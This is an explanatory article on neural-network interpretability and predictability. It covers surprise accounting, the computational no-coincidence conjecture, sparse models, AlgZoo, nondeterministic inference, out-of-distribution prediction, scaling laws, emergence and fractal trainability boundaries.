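The Alignment Research Center, which helped to fund this work, concluded that proofs are too strict for large networks. Its paper *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes "heuristic explanations", which treat things as unrelated until someone points out a connection. Mathematicians reason this way about π. Nobody has proved that a tenth of its digits are 0s, but mathematicians expect this because they know of nothing that favours any digit. Gabriel Wu's heuristic explanation of the network that finds the largest of four numbers estimated its accuracy much more closely than the proofs had. Unlike a proof, however, the explanation might turn out to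 be wrong if someone notices a connection it missed.

To judge such explanations, ARC adds up two quantities, both in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The surprise of the explanation counts the things that had to turn out a particular way for the explanation to work. ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. It has two halves, each with seven AND or OR gates, and a final gate that combines them. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 inputs.

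| Explanation | Its own surprise | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, TRUE and FALSE are equally likely, so each TRUE carries one bit of surprise. An OR gate gives TRUE for three of its four possible pairs of inputs, so noticing the final OR reduces the surprise to log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits, per TRUE. The last explanation is that one half is the exact negation of the other. If one half computed "a AND b", for example, the other would compute "(NOT a) OR (NOT b)", which is true exactly when "a AND b" is false. Exactly one half is therefore true for any input, so the final OR always gives TRUE and no surprise remains.

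The pattern of NOT gates reduces the total by less than a tenth of a bit, but the next step reduces it by 84 bits. A researcher who looked only at the immediate reduction might have stopped before reaching the larger one.

Under surprise accounting, a look-up table is a good enough explanation if no other explanation has a lower total surprise, as may happen when a network has memorised unrelated facts. ARC also uses the total to decide when to stop looking. If it equals the number of bits of selection that went into making the circuit, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

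However, the number of bits depends on which circuits one considers possible. Noticing an OR gate counts as one bit because ARC assumes that the gate was equally likely to be an AND. With four equally likely kinds of gate, it would count as two. Program-length complexity similarly depends on the choice of programming language. The number of bits of selection that went into a trained network is even harder to determine, though it can't exceed the number of bits needed to store the weights.

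### Describing features and weights

Description length can also help researchers choose how to divide up a network's activations. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each set of activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature is a direction in activation space. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) applies the minimum description length principle to these features. Under this principle, the best description takes the fewest bits in total.

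Suppose a layer has 512 activations of eight bits each, which take 4,096 bits to list. If the dictionary has 1,024 features, naming one takes ten bits and recording its strength takes perhaps eight. An input that uses five features needs 90 bits, plus a correction for whatever those features leave out. The dictionary itself takes about 4.2 million bits, but one copy serves every input. Ignoring the corrections, the bits saved exceed the size of the dictionary after about 1,050 inputs.

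Counting the dictionary as part of the explanation's length prevents a trivial solution. If researchers minimized only the number of features in each description, they could give every input its own feature. Each description would then mention a single feature, but the dictionary would list all the activations.

Features describe what the activations contain, but not what the network does with them. Dan Braun and colleagues therefore applied the idea to weights in 2025. Their method, parameter decomposition, splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. The aim is for each component to be simple and for only a few to matter for any one input. The researchers hope that each component will be one mechanism.

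Total description length can overstate how much there is to understand. A log of coin flips has no short description, but "it's random" covers everything interesting about it. In a 2026 post about ARC's work, a researcher there suggests using a measure called sophistication, which counts only the description of the pattern and leaves out the random remainder. If the parity network's ten exceptions follow no pattern, then "parity, with ten random exceptions" covers all there is to understand, though the bank would still want the list of exceptions.

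### A conjecture that explanations exist

These measures compare explanations, but they don't show that a good one exists. ARC's reason for expecting one comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who proposed that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, published in 2025, states a version of this as a precise conjecture.

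The conjecture is about reversible circuits, in which every output comes from exactly one input. A reversible circuit C with 3n input bits and 3n output bits has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. When n is 10, 1,048,576 inputs end in ten zeros. If the outputs were random, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of ending in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 of these inputs to produce such an output. The chance that none would is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits have property P for an obvious reason. For instance, a circuit that flips every bit turns final zeros into ones.

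According to the conjecture, there is a fast checking program V that reads a circuit and a piece of advice, and either accepts or rejects them, such that:

- for every circuit with property P, V accepts some piece of advice of reasonable length;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, V accepts no advice at all.

"Fast" and "reasonable length" mean that the running time and the length grow no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size. The advice serves as the explanation, and V tests whether it is convincing. V may sometimes accept advice about a circuit that lacks the property, so the advice doesn't have to be a proof. If V could never accept advice about such a circuit, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists think is false.

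No single circuit could refute the conjecture, because V can include the answers for any finite number of circuits. A refutation has to show that every fast checking program fails. One way would be to show that more than 1% of random reversible circuits have property P, since V would then have to accept too many of them. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote in reply to a reader that this would probably force ARC to abandon the conjecture, though he thought such a result very unlikely. If random circuits do almost always lack the property, a refutation would also prove that NP and coNP are different, which would settle the open problem of whether the complexity classes P and NP are equal. A refutation could still rely on an assumption that computer scientists believe but haven't proved.

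Anyone trying to disprove the computational no-coincidence conjecture might also find it easier to attack a stronger version. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* argues that, given a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself. Disproving one of those would show that either the conjecture or the assumption is false. A proof is unlikely, because ARC expects that the conjecture doesn't follow from the standard axioms of mathematics even if it is true. The conjecture isn't trivial, since it could be false, but it may be a long time before anyone knows whether it is.

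Some coincidences need no explanation beyond chance. Hilton points out that ten bits can specify about 1,000 possibilities, so if each has a 1% chance of being true, around ten will be true by luck.

Even if the conjecture is true, its explanations might not help people much. ARC thinks that an explanation probably need not be much longer than the circuit itself. Using one would take far less work than checking every input, but it would be no shorter than a full description of the circuit. ARC also isn't looking for explanations that humans can understand. And the explanations may be hard to find. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no fast method can learn anything from its code beyond what the program outputs. To get around this, an ARC researcher proposes watching a network during training and recording each piece of structure as it appears.

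### Training networks to have short explanations

Researchers can train a network to have a short explanation instead of searching for one in an existing network. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), from OpenAI, describes language models trained with most of their weights forced to zero, so that each unit connects to only a few others. For each simple task they chose, the researchers pruned the model down to the smallest circuit that could still do the task. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted text about equally well. When the researchers deleted a circuit and kept the rest of the model, the model became much worse at the task, so the circuits are necessary as well as sufficient.

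They could make a circuit as accurate as they liked by including more connections, which trades length for accuracy just as listing exceptions to parity does. The result doesn't show that existing dense models have short explanations, and if anything suggests that their circuits are much larger. To link the two kinds of model, the researchers trained a sparse model together with a dense one and added "bridges", linear maps that convert the activations of one into those of the other. A computation can start in the dense model, cross a bridge, continue in the sparse one, and still predict text well. This makes it more plausible that an explanation of the sparse model also applies to the dense one. But a trained map can make two systems look more alike than they are, as the work on alignment maps showed.

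*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models have individual explanations, which isn't true of Pythia-70m, a dense model. The paper also counts the zeros, which it calls trivially interpretable, to conclude that a large fraction of all the weights have explanations. The fraction of nonzero weights that have explanations is more informative, because if 99% of a model's weights are zero, 99% of its weights count as explained even if none of the nonzero ones are.

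### Networks with a few hundred weights

ARC has tested how far full explanations reach on much smaller networks. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) set the practical goal of learning more about a network's outputs by analysing its weights than by running it on random inputs. This is hard because random testing is already accurate. If a network is right 95% of the time, testing it on 10,000 random inputs will usually give its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. By 2026 ARC had a method that estimates the average output of simple layered networks more efficiently than random testing. But this result holds on average over networks with random weights, and trained networks have structure that random ones lack.

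ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in 2026, is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. The networks in one family take a list of numbers, one at a time, and must output the position of the second-largest.

The network for lists of two numbers has ten weights and makes a mistake about once in 13,000 lists. It gives each position a score, and the difference between the scores has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where x₀ and x₁ are the numbers. The coefficients a₀ and a₁ are positive, and their values depend on which of six wedge-shaped regions of the plane contains the point (x₀, x₁). In four of the regions, the answer is right as long as the correct coefficient is the larger one. In the other two, the coefficients have to be almost equal, and they match to about one part in 2,048. The mistakes come from that mismatch, and their rate can be predicted from its size.

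ARC counts 40 bits of surprise in this explanation: 14 for checking the signs and sizes of the weights, four for finding which coefficient is larger in the four regions, and 22 for the two near-matches. Almost no surprise remains. ARC judges that the 40 bits plausibly equal the amount of selection training applied, and so counts the network as fully understood. Estimating the network's accuracy took a handful of operations, whereas random testing would need tens of thousands of runs to match the estimate.

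This region-by-region method doesn't scale, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list, as the number of branches does in Aytekin's trees. For the 32-weight network that handles lists of three numbers, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks, and thinks it "more-or-less" understands the network. It has not managed this for the network that handles lists of ten numbers, which has 16 units and 432 weights and is right 95.3% of the time.

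ARC's researchers explained part of the trained network. One unit keeps track of the largest number before the latest one, and another records how much the latest number raised the maximum. Others store the largest of all the numbers except one. These quantities are useful because leaving out the largest number makes the second-largest the new maximum. The researchers used this idea to design their own 22-unit network, which is right 99% of the time. But they could interpret only five of the trained network's 16 units in this way, and most of the other 11 have many more connections, so their design doesn't show how the trained network does the task. ARC says it would be a major research breakthrough to estimate the trained network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as random testing does.

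Readers have since explained more of it. Martin Keane noticed that after a large number arrives, the pattern of which units are on is fairly stable, so one can combine the remaining steps into a single linear formula. In Keane's description, the units' activations follow a spiral as the network reads the list, and the angle along the spiral indicates a number's position. Keane hadn't yet turned this into an estimate of how often the network is right, which ARC had asked for.

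## Whether behaviour can be predicted before it is observed

ARC wanted to estimate how often a small network is right without testing it on thousands of lists. People who call networks predictable sometimes mean something like this, but they may also mean something much easier or harder. They may mean that a network will give the same output if it gets the same input again, that someone who has studied a trained network can tell how it will handle inputs it has never received, or that a company can forecast, before training a network, what it will be able to do.

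Evidence that a system is predictable in one sense is often poor evidence that it is predictable in another. A network that has memorised a log of coin flips will repeat every entry perfectly, but someone who has studied half of its answers cannot predict the other half from them. A company might forecast its next model's average exam score to within a point without knowing which questions the model will get wrong.

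### Getting the same answer twice

A language model usually picks each next word by a random draw, but its operator can switch this off by setting a number called the temperature to zero. The model then always picks the word with the highest score, so the same prompt should always produce the same text. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which a large open model, Qwen3-235B, was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

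All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 words or pieces of words. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight gave "New York City". A model chooses each new word based on the text it has already produced, so one different word can lead to more differences later.

The first difference comes from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 has no effect either. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. A forward pass adds up many long lists of numbers. When two words have almost equal scores, a tiny change in one of these sums can change which word scores higher.

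The order of the additions depends on how many requests the server is processing together, because the software divides up long sums differently for small and large batches. A user's answer can therefore change with the number of other people using the service. A common theory was that the order varies because a graphics chip does many additions at once and combines them in whatever order they finish, but Thinking Machines found that this doesn't happen in a typical forward pass. Multiplying the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on such a chip gives exactly the same result every time.

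So the server is deterministic, but its state includes everyone's requests, and a user knows only their own. The engineers fixed the problem by making the software add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch, after which all 1,000 answers were identical. The fix makes the software slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the usual software, 55 with the first version of the fix, and 42 with an improved one. The variation is a side effect of saving time and is not evidence about what is predictable in principle. Even without the fix, a forecast that the answer would place Feynman's birth in New York would have been right all 1,000 times.

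### Inputs the network has never received

Running a copy of a network on a new input shows only what the network will do with that input. Geiger and colleagues expect a good explanation to carry over to new inputs. If it does, a researcher should be able to use a mechanism found with ordinary inputs to predict behaviour on unusual ones. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* on five tasks, mostly using a Meta model with eight billion weights.

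Researchers wanted to forecast which of a model's answers would be wrong when they changed its prompts in ways that shouldn't matter. In one task, the prompt asks whether an item costs between $5 and $12, for example, and then gives its price. A simple algorithm for this has one variable for whether the price is above the lower limit and another for whether it is below the upper limit. The researchers used distributed alignment search, with linear maps, to find where the model stores such variables. They then made changes such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign, which lowered the model's accuracy from 96% to 91%.

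Their main method, counterfactual simulation, works as follows:

1. Run the model on the new prompt and record the activations that should hold the variable.
2. Copy them into runs on several other prompts, which the model is known to answer correctly.
3. Count how often those runs then give the answer that the algorithm predicts.

If the copied value nearly always has the predicted effect, the model has probably computed the variable in its usual way, and its answer to the new prompt is probably right. If not, the model may have reached its answer in some other way, which is a reason to distrust that answer.

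The researchers compared this with two simpler methods. One uses the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gives its own answer. The other is a probe trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the activations at the end of the prompt. Each score below is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. For confidence, the table shows the best of the four versions they tried.

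| Task | Change to the prompts | Counterfactual simulation | Confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price ranges | Another currency sign | 0.856 | 0.631 | 0.627 |
| Which name comes next | Names from another language | 0.997 | 0.767 | 0.607 |
| Recalling facts | Different worked examples | 0.931 | 0.739 | 0.858 |
| Following an instruction | Longer prompts | 0.860 | 0.931 | 0.830 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten comparisons of this kind. This is good evidence that a mechanism found on some inputs can be informative about others. But the method predicts only whether an answer is right, not what the answer will be, and it requires running the model on the new prompt and then several more times. Huang and colleagues also tried value probing, which takes less computation. It reads the variable's value from the activations and rates the model's answer as less likely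 to be right when the reading is close to the borderline between two values. Value probing can make a prediction before the model has answered, but it was usually less accurate.

Both methods also need someone to supply the algorithm. For exam questions in 57 subjects, the researchers knew little about the mechanism except that the questions are multiple choice. On ordinary versions of these questions, confidence did slightly better than counterfactual simulation (0.810 vs. 0.785).

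In these experiments, variables with higher interchange intervention accuracy generally gave better forecasts of whether the model's answer was right, but this pattern broke down as the accuracy approached 100%. Some variables in early layers controlled the model's answers very reliably when swapped but predicted correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues think the model computes these variables easily whether or not it then answers correctly. When two candidate locations for a variable in the network do equally well under swaps, Huang and colleagues suggest preferring the one that gives better forecasts.

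### A test on computer code

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, applied the same methods to computer code. Two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, wrote programs and then judged whether they were correct, answering only yes or no. Neither model judged well. Between 57% and 74% of the verdicts were right, depending on the model and the set of problems, when correct and incorrect programs are given equal weight. The researchers wanted to know which verdicts to trust, and whether a method fitted on one programming language would work on another.

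For Qwen3-Coder, value probing scored 0.728 on unfamiliar languages, compared with 0.668 for an ordinary probe and 0.643 for confidence. For gpt-oss, neither causal method scored significantly higher than the best simpler method. Changing the type of problem lowered scores more than changing the language. For Qwen3-Coder, every method fitted on algorithmic puzzles and then applied to practical programming tasks scored between 0.45 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing, while confidence scored 0.55.

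Campos and colleagues also found that successful swaps could be misleading. In some layers of gpt-oss, swapping the variable produced the intended verdict 91% to 95% of the time, but value probing there did no better than with randomly chosen directions. Value probing did better in earlier layers, where swaps worked only 54% to 64% of the time. A variable can therefore control a network's verdict without showing when the verdict is right. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* describes a related problem with circuits. Removing a circuit may suppress a behaviour on the test data even though the same circuit proves brittle on different data.

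The methods mostly detected which problems were hard. When Qwen3-Coder judged two programs for the same problem, one rightly and one wrongly, the fitted methods ranked the right verdict higher only about 62% of the time in an unfamiliar language. In a separate test, the researchers recorded the model's activations after it had read the problem but before it wrote any code. A probe on these activations predicted whether the program would pass its tests about as well as a probe with access to the finished program (0.891 compared with 0.886, in familiar languages). The first probe therefore predicts behaviour before it occurs, but it predicts only whether the model is likely to fail on a problem, not what the mistake will be.

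### Forecasting average loss

Before training, there are no learned weights to examine, so forecasters extrapolate from smaller models. They most reliably forecast the model's average loss over a large amount of new text. For each word, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. The loss is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 2.30 when p is 0.1.

Formulae that relate this average to the size of a network and its training are called scaling laws. A widely used one, from work by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022, has the form

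L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the average loss, N is the number of weights and D is the amount of training text. E is a floor, which exists because nobody can predict the next word perfectly. Researchers find the five constants by fitting the formula to small networks. To see how a forecast works, suppose that α and β are both 0.5, E is 2, and the other two terms are 0.4 each, so the loss is 2.8. With four times as many weights and four times as much text, both terms halve and the forecast is 2.4. Another fourfold increase in both gives 2.2.

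*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) describes scaling laws for this loss as well established but criticises attempts to forecast anything more specific. The claim that such a law holds is not trivial, because researchers fix the law's form and constants before they train the large network, whose loss could be quite different from the prediction.

A model's loss is an average over many pieces of text, and it can fall smoothly even when the losses on particular kinds of text do not. A larger model might be better at finishing news stories and worse at finishing sums, and if the text contains many news stories and few sums, the sums will barely affect the average. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites work from 2023 showing that models with nearly the same loss can differ substantially in how well they do particular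 tasks. In such cases, a company couldn't work out which of those models it would get, even from a perfect forecast of the loss.

### Sudden abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as models grew, which researchers call emergence. On some tasks, models below a certain size did about as well as chance, while larger ones did much better. If small models show no progress until an ability appears, one can't predict it by extrapolating from their results.

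Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that a sudden jump can be a product of how researchers score the task. Suppose that a model has to write a ten-digit answer to a sum, and that its chance of getting each digit right is the same and doesn't depend on the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is then the chance for one digit, multiplied by itself ten times:

| Each digit right | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
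|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer right | 0.1% | 11% | 35% | 60% | 90% |

If a researcher gives a model credit only for completely correct sums, its score stays near zero while it goes from very poor to fairly good at individual digits, and then rises rapidly. Scoring each digit would have shown the improvement earlier. The researcher could also have used the digit score to forecast the stricter one, which is the one that matters to anyone who needs the right total.

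This doesn't explain every case. Lourie and colleagues cite later work in which some jumps remained even when researchers changed the scoring. Other researchers have proposed that certain abilities depend on the loss falling below a threshold. Even so, a jump that nobody foresaw may have been predictable from a better measurement on small models, as jumps in addition are when sums are scored digit by digit.

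### Forecasting particular abilities

Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Samir Gadre and colleagues. They checked whether performance on each task followed a simple curve as the loss fell, one that rescaling the loss would turn into a straight line. It did for only 18 tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped, was too noisy to extrapolate, or showed no trend.

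The trends also depended heavily on the details of the experiment. On one question-answering task, models trained on the RedPajama text collection appeared to improve sooner than models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, when researchers measured the loss on web pages. When they measured the loss on computer code, the C4 models appeared to improve sooner. Two studies had ten tasks in common, and the trends looked different on three of them. On one of the three, a set of common-sense questions, performance rose and fell in one study but followed a regular trend in the other.

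The 39% figure counts the tasks that fit one family of curves in one set of experiments. A different family might fit some of the other 61%, so those tasks aren't necessarily unpredictable. For a set of yes-or-no questions, one study found no trend because its models' losses were too similar, while another study with a wider range of losses found one. Lourie and colleagues say that their conclusion applies to current practice and that better techniques may overcome the difficulties.

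Later that year, researchers at Apple defended forecasts of particular abilities. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss and predicted accuracy directly from the amount of computation used in training. Their formula is

−ln Q = A/C^α

where Q is accuracy, C is the amount of computation, and A and α are constants for each test. (On multiple-choice tests, they rescale Q so that chance counts as zero.) Suppose that a model gets 50% on a test and one with ten times the computation gets 71%. Then −ln Q has halved, from 0.69 to 0.35. The formula implies that it will halve again with each further tenfold increase, giving 84% and then 92%.

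They trained their own models, with up to 17 billion weights, and fitted the formula to the smaller ones. They then predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computation. The error averaged two percentage points across 12 tests, ranging from half a point on science questions to 5.6 points on school mathematics problems. A more flexible formula with six constants had an average error of 2.5 points but beat the simple one on six of the 12 tests, so these results don't show that the simple formula is the right one.

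Krajewski and colleagues avoided two of the difficulties that Lourie and colleagues had found by keeping to one training recipe, with a fixed ratio of text to weights, and by leaving out any model that scored less than five points above chance, because such scores were too noisy. Their forecasts therefore cover only how fast an existing ability will improve. They don't address the original question about emergence, which was when a missing ability will appear. Companies also usually train a model further after this stage, for instance to follow instructions. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that this can substantially change performance on tasks without changing the computation included in the formula.

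A successful forecast of a test score may still leave results on individual questions unpredictable. According to Krajewski and colleagues, OpenAI forecast GPT-4's average result on a set of programming problems from models trained with as little as a thousandth of the computation. OpenAI also noted that performance on some individual problems didn't improve steadily, although the overall trend was smooth. A forecast of the average is useful for deciding whether to spend money on a larger model, but much less useful for judging whether the model will make a mistake on one dangerous request.

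*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a neural network instead of a fixed formula to forecast how well a model will perform on a task. The network was trained on the records of many publicly available models, and it forecasts from a model's accuracy so far and its loss on individual pieces of text. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped curve, and it also worked on kinds of model and tasks that it hadn't seen in training. The network needs a model's earlier results, so it extends a trend that has already begun.

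This is more reason not to treat the failure of a simple curve as evidence that a task is unpredictable. But the forecaster is a neural network, so a company can use it to predict a result without learning why that result should occur.

### When small changes decide whether training works

All these forecasts assume that training succeeds, which can depend on minute differences in the settings. Sohl-Dickstein (2024) showed this in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, using networks with only 272 weights each, in two layers. He varied each layer's learning rate, the size of the steps by which training adjusts its weights, and kept everything else the same, including the random starting weights. If the steps are too large, the loss grows without limit instead of falling.

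Jascha Sohl-Dickstein trained a network for each pair of learning rates on a 4,096 by 4,096 grid and coloured the point blue if training worked and red if it failed. He then zoomed in on the boundary, doubling the magnification about 50 times. The boundary had fine detail at every scale, across a range of more than ten billion to one, and never became smooth, so a red point could lie extremely close to a blue one. The same thing happened in all six versions of the experiment, including one in which each training step used a random sample of the data.

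A boundary with detail at every scale is called a fractal, and its dimension measures how thoroughly it fills the space around it. A smooth line has dimension 1 and a solid area has dimension 2. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025) gives the dimensions that Sohl-Dickstein found as 1.17 to 1.98. These numbers show how much it would help to specify the learning rates more exactly. If one knows them only to within a distance ε, then the outcome is in doubt for points within about ε of the boundary, and for a boundary of dimension d the area of this doubtful region shrinks roughly in proportion to

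ε^(2 − d)

Specifying the rates ten times more precisely would remove 90% of the area where the outcome is in doubt if the boundary were smooth, about 85% if the boundary had a dimension of 1.17, and less than 5% if it had a dimension of 1.98.

The outcome at any point is still fixed. Anyone can find it by training the network for 500 or 1,000 steps, but near the boundary they can't infer it from the outcomes at neighbouring points. This resembles chaos, except that the small errors are in the settings rather than the starting state. Far from the boundary, neighbouring points have the same outcome, so it is easy to forecast. Sohl-Dickstein chose by hand which regions to examine, and he points out that parts of the boundary are not fractal. When the first layer's learning rate is very small, for example, only the second layer learns, and there is an exact formula for its training.

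Engineers can't just stay far from the boundary, because the best settings are usually close to it, but they may be able to make it smoother. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) found fractal boundaries with very simple loss functions, so a network's complexity needn't be the cause. The boundaries were fractal only when the loss function's roughness exceeded a threshold.
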